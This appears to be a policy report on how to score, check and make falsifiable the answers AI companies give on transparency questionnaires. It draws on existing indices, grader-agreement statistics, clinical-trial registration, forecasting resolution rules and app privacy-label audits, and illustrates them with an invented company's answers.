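Bloom and colleagues tested the scores by interviewing 222 firms a second time, with a different interviewer and a different plant manager. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. The US Census Bureau runs a similar survey in which managers choose from lists of answers instead of responding to open questions. In about 500 cases, two managers at the same plant completed it separately. Their scores had a correlation of 0.5, so the fixed options did not make the answers more consistent. Bloom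 and colleagues conclude from this correlation that about half of the management score is measurement error.

Two managers may also disagree because they know different things. To measure disagreement between graders separately, the survey has one supervisor for every five interviewers. The supervisor listens to many of the calls and scores them independently. An AI questionnaire can do the same by having two people grade the same written answer.

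With this much noise, small gaps between companies mean very little. The survey's researchers mostly compare averages over many firms, where the errors tend to cancel out. That doesn't happen when an organiser ranks 25 AI companies on one reading of each report.

### What earns AI companies points

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A developer earns a point for each item it discloses, such as the name of its web crawler and how website owners can opt out. Each indicator has notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. Points are for openness rather than good practice, so a developer that doesn't know how much energy its training used can still earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that knows.

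*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it includes examples of good answers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write the standard, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A report partly satisfied a criterion if it gave the minimum details, and fully satisfied it if it gave most of a longer list. Companies that withheld a detail for security reasons could still get credit if an outside party vouched for it.

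The Future of Life Institute lets its seven reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators. They judge each company against absolute standards and write a justification for each grade. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

| Scoring system | Credit for | Graders | Company's say | Latest results |
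|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | Each of 100 disclosures | Two team members, separately | One week to respond to a draft score | Average 41 out of 100; IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| Reed and colleagues, October 2025 | Minimum details (partial) or most of the full list (full) | Usually two analysts, then all three authors together | Could object before the authors finalised the results | Some report met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly; none met the other 7 |
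| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Reviewers' judgment of 37 indicators | Seven outside experts | Could submit evidence in a survey | Anthropic highest with a C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

Letting companies respond to draft scores makes a large difference to the results. After Wan and colleagues sent out draft scores, companies corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some gains came from correcting graders' mistakes and others from new information, but both favoured companies with staff to spare for emails and meetings. An organiser could reduce this advantage by publishing the draft score, the company's objection and the final score side by side.

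Changes to the criteria also affect scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average score on the transparency index fell from 58 to about 41 in 2025. But that year Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, made several existing ones stricter and left only 9 unchanged. Part of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power it used for training. An organiser who wants to track a trend should keep a core of identical items or score one year's reports under both versions of the criteria.

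Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in the Future of Life Institute's index with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth on the American scale the institute uses.

Several rubrics cover companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle their models' most dangerous capabilities. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria with 21 indicators and suggested applying them through surveys, audits, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, see each other's reasons and grade again. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In the Future of Life Institute's latest index, Anthropic got the best grade for its framework,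 a B-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- although neither had published a framework, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. A reader who saw only the D- might assume that they had published weak frameworks.

CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies and grades them from A to D-, penalises generic wording more directly than any of these systems. For many written answers on its climate questionnaire, a company earns full points only if its explanation is company-specific, meaning it refers to the company's own sites, products, activities or methods. A steelmaker that wrote "floods could disrupt our operations" would earn more points by naming its riverside plant and stating what a flood there would cost. Graders can apply this test without technical knowledge, but a company can get around it by inserting a plant's name into an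 otherwise generic sentence.

### Four scores for one answer

A rubric for an AI questionnaire can separately score the qualities that these systems tend to combine. The rubric below, for a question about testing, has four scores with three levels each.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | No answer in the form | A hedged or partial answer | A definite answer, including "we don't do this" |
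| Specificity | Any company could have written it | Gives some of these: who tested, on what dates, how many attempts, what result | Gives all four |
| Evidence | Points to nothing | Names a record that the public can't open | Gives a public document and the place in it |
| Confirmation | Nobody outside the company has checked it | A checker has confirmed part of it | A checker has confirmed all of it |

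Two graders can assign the first three scores from the text. Confirmation can't be scored until someone has opened the evidence. Suppose the organiser has looked up Annex B of Brackwater's system card and found the same counts as in Answer D, but hasn't confirmed who approved the release.

| Brackwater's answer (invented) | Presence | Specificity | Evidence | Confirmation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
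| A ("We test our models rigorously") | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B (copied from the policy page) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C (internal red team) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D (outside test of Heron 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Answer B comes last because it hedges, while A at least commits the company to having tested. C gets only 1 for specificity because it gives no dates or results. It gets 0 for evidence because, under a strict reading, the internal platform it names, Gauntlet, isn't a record. Some graders might give it a point for naming the platform, so the graders should write down their decision and apply it to every company.

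The totals put the answers in a sensible order, but they are poor scores to publish because they can hide what is wrong with an answer. If Brackwater had sent only a link to the right page of its system card, it would have scored 0 for presence, 0 for specificity and 2 for evidence, giving it the same total as Answer A. Answer A is a bare claim, which has the opposite fault to a bare link, so the organiser would need to send a different follow-up question in each case.

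A worse problem is that a false answer can outscore an honest one. Suppose Annex B reported 310 failures instead of 31. Answer D would drop to 0 for confirmation, but its total would still be 6, twice that of Answer C, which may well be honest. A contradicted answer should therefore be marked as contradicted and given no total.

Totals make more sense in the World Management Survey. Scur and colleagues found that factories scoring well on one of its 18 topics tend to score well on the others, so an average captures something the topics share. Brackwater's four scores don't follow this pattern, because a company can easily be specific without giving any evidence.

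The rubric scores the answer, not the practice it describes. A company that writes "we ran no tests before this release" gets 2 for presence, because a lower score would encourage companies to hide the fact. Whether releasing an untested model was acceptable is a separate judgment that the organiser should keep out of these scores.

### How to tell whether graders agree

The simplest check on scoring is to count how often two graders give the same score. Wan and colleagues did this for their 1,300 decisions (100 indicators for each of 13 companies) and found 138 disagreements, an agreement rate of 89.4%. They settled each disagreement by discussion.

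Raw agreement can look better than it is when most answers deserve the same score. Suppose two graders label 100 answers as either specific or general:

| | Grader 2: specific | Grader 2: general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: specific | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Grader 1: general | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But two graders who each labelled nine answers in ten as general without reading them would agree most of the time too. They would both pick "general" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both pick "specific" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the real agreement exceeds this level:

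κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows that kappa is so low because the graders agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them called specific. If the 100 answers had been split evenly between the two labels, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

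The same calculation gives a rough kappa for the transparency index. Companies averaged about 31 points before they responded. If both scorers awarded points at about that rate, chance agreement would be 57% and kappa about 0.75. That is good agreement, probably largely because the indicators are narrow and yes-or-no.

For scales with more than two levels, weighted kappa treats a one-level disagreement between graders as less serious than a two-level one. Correlation, the measure used in the World Management Survey, can miss a consistent difference in how strictly graders score. If one grader always gives one point more than the other, their scores have a correlation of 1 even though they never agree.

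An organiser should calculate kappa separately for each of the four scores. If presence gets 0.8 and specificity gets 0.4, the specificity anchors need rewriting, and a single kappa for the whole rubric might not show that. The kappas should be calculated on a practice batch, so that the graders can fix the anchors before grading the real answers.

### Can a language model do the grading?

The best recent test in AI reporting covers only the first half of the job, finding information. Wan and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it research the six developers that hadn't submitted a report. On average, for each company, it missed information the human team had found on 8 indicators and found information the team had missed on 13. It did best on facts scattered over many web pages and worst on facts that required close reading of a long technical document.

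The agent also returned material that only looked relevant. Deciding which findings met an indicator took expert knowledge, and that decision is close to grading. Jaworski and Sutton's check of their model left a similar gap because it did not cover the quality ratings. Current models are much more capable than Claude 4, so these error rates are probably out of date, but an organiser still can't assume that a new model interprets a particular rubric as intended.

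Checking whether a model can serve as the second grader takes little work. Two people grade 100 answers, the model grades the same 100, and the organiser compares the kappa between the model and each person with the kappa between the two people. If the figures are similar, the model can take that role, with a person settling disagreements. Reports that follow STREAM already have to state which model did the grading, how it worked, and whether anyone compared it with human graders. A company marked down by a competitor's model will have a reason to complain, and Anthropic was one of the six companies that the Claude agent researched. Using models from two developers would help.

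### Writing for the rubric

Once a rubric is public, companies learn which words to use. Ema and colleagues warn of this by citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming for it. If points go to any number, Brackwater's policy manager can improve Answer A in a minute:

> **Answer A, revised (invented).** Safety is at the heart of everything that all 214 of us do at Brackwater. In 2025 we held 48 safety meetings and tested our models rigorously.

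The new version has two numbers and a date, but it still gets 0 for specificity under the rubric above because none of these details is about who tested, when, how often or with what result. Anchors that name the required facts are therefore harder to exploit than anchors that reward detail in general.

A relevant number can be unhelpful without something to compare it with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model's scores on six tests of chemical and biological knowledge next to those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is rough because the human score came from a harder version of the test. Nothing suggests that Google DeepMind was trying to game a rubric, but a grader who gave a point for each score in its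 report would have missed how the model compared with experts, which was the most important fact about the scores.

The World Management Survey avoids gaming by hiding its scoring grid. A public body can't do that for long, because companies would work out the criteria from the first published scores, and it would be unfair to mark them down for omitting something nobody had asked for. Publishing the rubric also shows companies what to report, and STREAM was intended as a checklist for developers. If a company learns from the rubric that it needs a failure count and finds one, the rubric has worked, provided the count is real. Writing answers to fit a rubric is harmful mainly when the rubric rewards particular phrases.

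Organisers can also raise the standard as companies catch up. Developers used to earn a point in the transparency index for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 Wan and colleagues began to require a list of the capabilities that the developer had specifically optimised for. As a result, scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

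### The dispute over rankings

In June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of Hiroshima reports at a meeting in Tokyo. Most of the people they had interviewed attended, along with Japanese officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly, mainly out of concern that simple scores would give companies less reason to take part in a voluntary scheme. Some stakeholders argued that a company should never be worse off for having reported, and that submitting a report deserves praise in itself.

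Ema and colleagues largely accepted this. They describe the framework as "credit for transparency efforts" and argue that any evaluation should consider a company's industry and culture. They would leave audits and quality checks to separate schemes.

The worry about participation is reasonable, and the transparency index gives it some support. In 2024, 14 companies prepared reports for the index, but only 7 did in 2025. Companies that declined said, for example, that their team was too busy or that this kind of transparency doesn't suit a company selling to businesses. Wan and colleagues don't list fear of a low score among the reasons, but few companies would admit to that.

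On the other hand, scoring seems to have led companies to disclose facts that praise had not elicited. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Bogen and colleagues point out that comparison is also one of the Hiroshima framework's stated purposes. Customers choosing between two suppliers will compare them anyway, and without a careful score they may prefer the longer report.

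Much of the unfairness that the Tokyo participants feared comes from scoring only the companies that volunteer. If a company can avoid a bad grade by staying silent, taking part is a risk. Wan and colleagues removed the advantage of staying silent by preparing reports themselves for six companies that hadn't submitted one, including Anthropic and xAI. CDP gives an F to companies that don't provide enough information when asked. For the Hiroshima framework, an outside group could use public documents to score Meta and Mistral, which sent no report in the first round.

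The argument about culture is a weaker objection to the rubric above than it sounds. Economists faced the same objection to the World Management Survey, that its idea of good management might suit only English-speaking countries. Scur and colleagues found that the link between the survey's scores and firms' performance doesn't differ between countries. Many of its interviewers also speak to firms in several countries so that they apply one standard. Whether an answer gives a date and a document depends even less on culture. Industry matters, because a school has no models to test, so graders should leave out questions that don't apply. Reed and colleagues handled STREAM this way and counted, for example, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of o3's tests.

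The OECD could publish the scores for each answer without adding them up or ranking the companies. A customer who cares about testing would look at the testing scores, and a company with a poor evidence score could fix it by adding a page number. Journalists would probably add up the scores themselves, and researchers could too, but they would have to defend their totals, and a company could point to its four separate scores.

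## What must a claim contain before it can be shown false?

A company with a low evidence score knows that readers can't check its answer, but not what to add. To show that a claim is false, a reader has to know what would contradict it and where to look, which can take up to seven pieces of information. The table lists them using Answer D from Brackwater, the invented company. The third column has a vaguer version of each piece, and the last has the excuse Brackwater could then use.

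| What the claim needs | In Answer D | Vaguer version | Brackwater's excuse if challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Heron 3 | "our model" | "You tested a different model." |
| Action or property | Gave usable help with cyberattacks | "behaved unsafely" | "We don't count that reply as unsafe." |
| Quantity | 31 of 1,200 requests | "a small number of requests" | "We consider 300 a small number." |
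| Period | Limit published on 13 January, tests from 3 February | "before release" | "We set the limit before we saw the results." |
| Conditions | Pellam Security sent the requests, and repeated the same ones in March | "in testing" | "Your requests were harder than ours." |
| Source of evidence | Annex B of the Heron 3 system card | "our records" | "Our records show 31." |
| Refuting observation | A released model that failed more than 2% of the time | "an acceptable failure rate" | "We accepted that rate." |

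Companies rarely state what observation would refute their answer. In Answer D, readers can work it out from the other details, because the answer is false if Annex B gives 310 failures or if the 2% limit first appeared online in March. Finishing the sentence "This would be false if..." is still a useful exercise for whoever drafts an answer. A drafter who can't finish it has probably written something like Answer A.

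Answer D also has a gap in its first row. Brackwater retrained Heron 3 after the February test but doesn't say whether the version Pellam retested in March is the one customers received on 18 March. Build numbers for the two versions would show whether they match.

### Repairing Answer C

Answer C described an internal red team's routine without naming a model, a date, a result or the threshold for release. Here is a version with those details added:

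> **Answer C, repaired (invented).** We released Heron 3 Mini, build 3.1.4, on 24 June 2025. From 2 to 20 June our eleven-person red team ran 4,050 attack prompts on that build, 450 in each of nine risk categories, and scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 5 (complete help). Under the limit we published on 13 January, the average score must be below 1.0 in every category. The highest average was 0.8, for cyberattacks, where 21 replies scored 4 or 5. Our only other release in the first half of 2025, Heron 3, also met this limit. Annex B of the Heron 3 Mini system card gives all the scores. The prompts are confidential, but regulators can ask for them.

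The number of high scores matters because an average doesn't show it. A category average of 0.8 could mean that 360 of the 450 replies scored 1 and the rest 0, which sounds harmless. It could also mean that 72 replies scored 5 and the rest 0, so the model gave complete help about one time in six.

A reader could now refute parts of the answer by finding a third model that Brackwater released in those six months, or evidence that it published the limit after the tests. Readers must still take Brackwater's word for the scores unless a regulator asks for the logs, so the repaired answer is weaker than Answer D.

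### Four levels of detail in medical trials

A trial can measure a patient's health in many ways, so medical researchers use public databases such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs, to preregister the outcomes they plan to measure. *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011) divides the registered outcomes into four levels of detail. The last column applies these levels to Brackwater's test.

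| Level | Trial of an anxiety treatment | Pellam's test of Heron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain | Anxiety | Help with cyberattacks |
| 2. Specific measurement | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | Pellam's set of 1,200 requests |
| 3. Specific metric | Change since the start of the trial | Whether each reply gave usable help |
| 4. Method of aggregation | Share of patients whose score fell by at least half | Share of requests that got usable help |

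Zarin and colleagues checked the main outcome in 100 randomly chosen registrations. Only 13% reached level 4, while 26% reached level 3, 25% reached level 2, and 36% gave only the domain, which is like writing "we test for cyber risks". Researchers in the last two groups could still choose both the metric and the method of aggregation after seeing their data.

An entry can look precise and still leave many choices open. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, give the example of a trial that registered a named depression questionnaire and the four weeks when patients would complete it. Up to 27 different results could have matched that entry. Their updated guidance has six elements, including the time point and any cutoff. Pellam's test also depends on a cutoff, between "usable" and useless help, which Answer D doesn't define.

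*An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) examined how registry entries changed over time for 75 trials with posted results. Researchers had completely defined 12.8% of outcomes when they first registered and 74.5% in the latest version, so much of the detail came too late to stop anyone from choosing a flattering result. One likely reason for the increase is that researchers have to fill in a results table at the end, and they can't label its rows without saying exactly what they measured. An AI questionnaire could similarly ask companies to submit the empty results table, with every row and column labelled, before they run a test.

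The same study used language models to find incomplete definitions. The models caught 91% of them and were right about 98% of the definitions they flagged. The whole analysis, which also compared old and new entries, cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial. An organiser could run a similar check while a company is still filling in its form.

A complete entry can still be false. Zarin and colleagues point out that the registry's staff can reject an average age of 624 years but cannot tell whether 62.4 is right.

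### Questions a neutral judge can settle

Forecasters have to write questions whose answers nobody can dispute later, because someone will decide who predicted correctly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could give it a definite answer. *'Operationalizable' questions* lists "Will the US decline as a world power?" among its examples of questions that fail. Even a clairvoyant who saw everything that happens to the US would need to know what "decline" meant.

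FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives an example that seems clearer, which is whether Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, will expand to London. That could mean a press release, a permit for testing or a paying passenger, and these could come months apart. The remedy is a resolution rule, which sets out in advance what counts as "yes" and when. Here is one for Brackwater:

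The following question and its rule are invented. "Will Brackwater publish a system card for every model it releases in 2027?" Under the rule, a release is the first day on which a paying customer can use a model with a new version number. The answer is "yes" if Brackwater's public website had a system card for each model by the end of that model's release day. The judge will use the Internet Archive's saved copies of the site or, if there are none, the emails Brackwater sent to customers. If Brackwater releases no models in 2027, the question is void.

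The rule has a fallback source because websites disappear. *Systematizing Epistemics*, which discusses how to settle forecasts, similarly suggests deciding beforehand what to do if a data source closes or changes its method.

Answer C shows the difference between the clairvoyance test and a resolution rule. A clairvoyant could look inside Brackwater, read the hidden threshold and check whether every model met it, but a judge applying a resolution rule needs evidence an ordinary person can get.

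A question can also be easy to settle but fail to capture what the asker wants to know, which *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls misalignment. Under the rule above, Brackwater could earn a "yes" with a one-page system card that contains no test results. To prevent this, the organiser would have to specify what the card must contain.

### Promises about the future

A promise can't be false on the day a company makes it, so it needs a date by which a reader can tell whether the company kept it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, contains both kinds. Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which anyone can check with a calendar. It also writes, "We will regularly conduct an internal review of our implementation of this policy". No gap between reviews would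 clearly break that promise. A testable version might be:

A suggested rewrite is: "By 31 December 2026, and every six months after that, we will finish an internal review of how we implement this policy. Within 30 days of each deadline, we will publish either the date we finished and the number of departures from the policy we found, or the reason we missed the deadline."

Companies also need to be able to change their plans, and readers need to see when they do. Anthropic says the public goals in its safety roadmap are not hard commitments, and it archives the old ones. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records a goal of "world-class internal red-teaming", set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027 and marked complete on 6 October. The dates are easy to check, but "world-class" isn't. The policy has a better test, which is whether the internal team finds more ways around the safeguards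 than all the outsiders in the company's reward programme. Anthropic could let readers judge this by publishing how many each group found in the same weeks.

A company that is unsure whether it will meet a goal can give a probability. If it gives one goal an 80% chance and misses it, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong. But if it gives ten unrelated goals an 80% chance each and meets only three, its estimates were almost certainly too high, because with accurate estimates there would be less than a one in a thousand chance of meeting three or fewer.

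### Claims that something has not happened

It is hard to prove that something never happened, but easy to disprove it with one example, provided everyone agrees on what would count. Anthropic argues that if one AI developer paused for safety while others raced ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. It then writes that "this situation has not yet arisen". That could mean that no developer has paused, or that a pause has not made the world less safe. Only the first is easy to check:

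The claim could be rewritten as "As of 8 July 2026, we know of no developer on the attached list that has publicly announced delaying a training run or release by 30 days or more for safety reasons. We searched the developers' websites and news reports since January 2023."

The claim "we know of no company that has announced a pause" can be checked if it also specifies where to look, the period covered and the minimum length of a pause. A reader could then refute it by finding one such announcement. The qualifier "we know of" is honest because a company could pause without telling anyone.

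On a questionnaire, the most common claim of this kind will probably be that a company has had no serious incidents. The meaning of "serious" is often unsettled even in law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the US has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident, four years after passing a law that requires companies to report them. A company should therefore give its definition and the number of reports it received and investigated. "None of the 212 reports we investigated met this definition" is much more informative than "no incidents", which a company that never looked could also say.

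Test results with no failures need similar care. If Pellam had counted no failures in its 1,200 requests, Brackwater could write "no failures in 1,200 requests", but it couldn't claim that Heron 3 never helps with cyberattacks. A model that fails on average once in every 400 requests would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,200 without a failure.

### Claims about judgement and culture

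In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind describes its internal governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive". Nobody can refute "comprehensive", but the company could give the facts behind that judgement. In this rewrite, the letters stand for figures that only Google DeepMind knows:

The answer could instead read, "A committee must approve each public release of a frontier model, and we list its members on our website. In the 12 months to 17 April 2026, it considered W releases, approved X as proposed, delayed Y and rejected Z."

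These figures would give a reader something to ask about, but they wouldn't be enough to judge whether the governance is good, because a committee that never delays anything may be reviewing very safe models.

Claims about culture can be checkable too. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says its security programme "promotes security awareness across the organization". It could report how many employees finished security training last year, and how many reported the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

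Some judgements decide whether a company has kept its other promises. Anthropic now relies more on making a strong argument that a model is safe than on fixed lists of safeguards. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company both promises a good argument and decides what counts as one. Independent reviewers would help, and Anthropic plans to use them in some cases. A company can also write down in advance what evidence would change its mind.

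### Escape clauses

Google DeepMind writes, "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments". This has the same loopholes as Brackwater's Answer B, so nothing the company did could break it. A firmer version could keep the freedom to make exceptions:

The commitment could be rewritten as "Before we first release a model that has reached one of our critical capability levels, we will give a government testing body at least 20 working days to test it. If we release the model without doing this, we will publish the reason on the same day."

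"Critical capability levels" are Google DeepMind's term for the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections.

Anthropic can withhold text from the public versions of its risk reports for several reasons, including public safety, but its policy requires it to disclose that each redaction exists. A questionnaire could make exceptions under "where appropriate" visible in the same way, by requiring the company to state how often it decided that something was not appropriate and who decided.

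### When a precise number is the wrong answer

Pellam's count of 31 failures in 1,200 requests is exact, but the 2.6% failure rate is only an estimate of how Heron 3 would respond to other requests of the same kind. If the 1,200 were a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.8% to 3.6%, so the February result didn't prove that the model was over the 2% limit, although holding the release was sensible. The March result of 9 failures gives a range of roughly 0.4% to 1.4%, which is below the limit.

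Brackwater should have said whether its limit applied to the observed rate or to the top of the range. At 1,200 requests, a model with 24 failures would meet a limit on the observed rate, but a limit on the top of the range would allow no more than 14. Writing "2.583%" would not make the estimate more precise.

Something can be precisely defined and still be hard to measure. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The company explains that if progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one, not the 18-fold gain a reader might assume. Yet Anthropic revised how it applies the threshold in both April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

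A number can also be more precise than the science supports. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule that required a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and a dangerous level of capability, because it thought nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be. That is a fair reason, but readers lost a number they could hold the company to. Anthropic could have kept some of that accountability by making the buffer provisional and publicly explaining each change.

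Sometimes "we do not know" is the best answer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, one of its upcoming models, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Such a statement is hard to refute, and a company could say the same about almost anything, so it should lead to some action. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. On a questionnaire, a company that doesn't know should say what it tested, what would settle the question and what precautions it is taking until then.

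### Fixing a claim now and revealing it later

Some claims are too sensitive to publish straight away. If Brackwater published Pellam's 1,200 requests before the test, its engineers could train Heron 3 to refuse exactly those, and attackers could study them. But if it published them only afterwards, nobody could tell whether it had removed the hardest ones.

One solution is a sealed deposit. Brackwater gives the list to someone independent, such as a notary or a regulator, who records the date and keeps the list until an agreed day. The company can't change or lose it, but has to trust the holder not to leak it.

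A cryptographic hash avoids handing over the document. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint is always 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, changing a single comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. Brackwater could use one like this:

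1. It puts the requests, the 2% limit and the definition of "usable help" in one file, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It calculates the fingerprint and sends it to the organiser, who publishes it with the date.
3. Pellam runs the test.
4. On an agreed date Brackwater releases the file, publicly or only to a regulator. Anyone who has it can calculate the fingerprint again and compare.

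The random characters prevent guessing. If the file contained only "limit: 2%", an outsider could calculate the fingerprints of "limit: 1%", "limit: 2%" and so on until one matched.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file hasn't changed, but not that its contents are true. Nor does a different fingerprint show that the change was important. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, recorded completely different fingerprints for the web page of OpenAI's governance framework in July and August 2026. Only one of the eight sentences it compared had changed, and that sentence was about a featured article elsewhere on the site.

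A company could also cheat by publishing fingerprints of ten files, each with a different limit, and later revealing only the one that suited it. The organiser should accept only one fingerprint per question and publish a deadline for revealing the file. If the company misses it, the organiser can mark the claim as "not revealed". A sealed copy held by a regulator would prevent the company from refusing to reveal the file.

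## Who checks the answers, and what happens when one is false?

A company can state exactly what would refute its claim, but the claim will still go unchallenged if nobody checks the evidence. The Hiroshima framework assigns nobody to do this. OECD staff check only eligibility, completeness and links, and the OECD says on the page where it publishes the reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" their content beforehand.

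The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for knowingly giving inaccurate information or acting in a way that does not match its report. The other three grounds for removal are administrative: being based in an ineligible country, letting more than a year pass without a new report, and ignoring a request for a further submission.

There is no public sign that the OECD has ever removed an organisation. At the end of November 2026, all 25 reports from 2025 were still on its website, although at least eight of the organisations that filed them, including Amazon and SoftBank, had filed nothing for more than a year. The OECD lists reports and participants separately, so a removed organisation's report could stay online. The published rules give outsiders no way to complain about a false report and don't name anyone to investigate one.

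The fourth ground favours vague answers. Brackwater, the invented company, could lose its listing over Answer D if Pellam's annex showed 310 failures instead of 31. It could hardly lose its listing over Answer A ("We test our models rigorously"), because almost any amount of testing would fit that claim.

### What happened with app privacy labels

Phone apps provide the best large-scale test of self-declared answers. In December 2020 Apple introduced a form on which developers declare the data their apps collect, and Google launched one for Android in 2022. The answers appear in the app store as a privacy label. Apple has said it does not verify the answers, but an outsider can install an app, record what it sends over the internet and compare that with the label.

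*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) checked iPhone apps' privacy labels against the data the apps sent. Apple's form for these labels lists 32 kinds of data, such as precise location, and six purposes, such as advertising. The researchers' program tapped through each app for three minutes, recorded the data it sent, and inferred the purpose from clues such as where the data went. Of 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had labels that did not match their behaviour. Most of these labels left out data that the app collected, and 1,628 gave a wrong purpose.

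The 67% covers only apps the researchers chose because their code could obtain sensitive data or their labels contradicted their privacy policies, so it is not a rate for all iPhone apps. About 89% of the mismatches the program reported were real, but it found only about 61% of those that existed. When students explored 81 apps by hand, they found faulty labels on 64, while the program flagged 49.

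Android's labels did no better. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues ran almost 5,000 apps and compared each app's behaviour with its label (*Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*). Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues used language models to compare labels with developers' own privacy policies (*PrivPRISM*, 2026).

| Researchers | What they compared with the label | Apps | Labels that did not match |
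|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Data the iPhone app sent | 5,102 | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Behaviour of the Android app | almost 5,000 | 81% |
| Silva and colleagues | Privacy policy of the Android game | 7,770 | 53% |
| Silva and colleagues | Privacy policy of other Android apps | 1,711 | 61% |

The researchers chose their apps and defined a mismatch differently, so the table doesn't show that Android developers are less honest than iPhone developers.

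Many of the errors were probably unintentional. Developers build other companies' software into their apps, for example to show adverts, and must declare what data it collects. Xiao and colleagues checked the advice that 18 suppliers of such software gave developers about filling in Apple's form, and found that 14 gave advice that was incomplete, wrong or vague. Facebook told developers that it "may receive" certain information, and 694 of the 908 apps that used its software did not declare what it collected. But Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of the mismatches they found to the app's own core code.

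When a company builds a product on someone else's AI model, its answer about testing may only repeat what the supplier said, so a questionnaire should ask which answers rely on a supplier's claims.

Some answers on the fixed form were still false, but every developer chose from the same 32 kinds of data, so a program could compare thousands of labels with recorded traffic and count the errors. Nobody could check 25 essays about responsible testing this way.

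### Ways to check an answer

Most AI governance answers describe events inside the company, so a checker will usually need more than one method. The table applies six methods to Answer D, in which Pellam tested Heron 3 twice and Ines Falk approved the release.

| Method | What it might reveal about Answer D | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Heron 3 helps with cyberattacks far more often than 0.75% of the time | Who approved the release, and when |
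| Document request | Pellam's logs show 310 failures | Anything that staff never recorded |
| Auditor | The contract, logs and approval do not fit together | Whatever the auditor overlooks |
| Whistleblower | A manager pressed Falk to approve the release | Whatever staff are afraid to report |
| Comparison with other statements | A blog post gives a different release date | A false claim that the company repeats everywhere |
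| Random audit | Which answers to check by the other methods | False answers that the draw leaves out |

Outside testing worked for privacy labels because the data left the phone. It would also work for a claim about how a public model behaves, if the tester can still get the version named in the answer. Brackwater may have updated Heron 3 several times since March.

Document requests work only if the documents still exist. California's advanced AI law, SB 53, requires a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. A questionnaire organiser could similarly ask companies to keep the records behind every answer.

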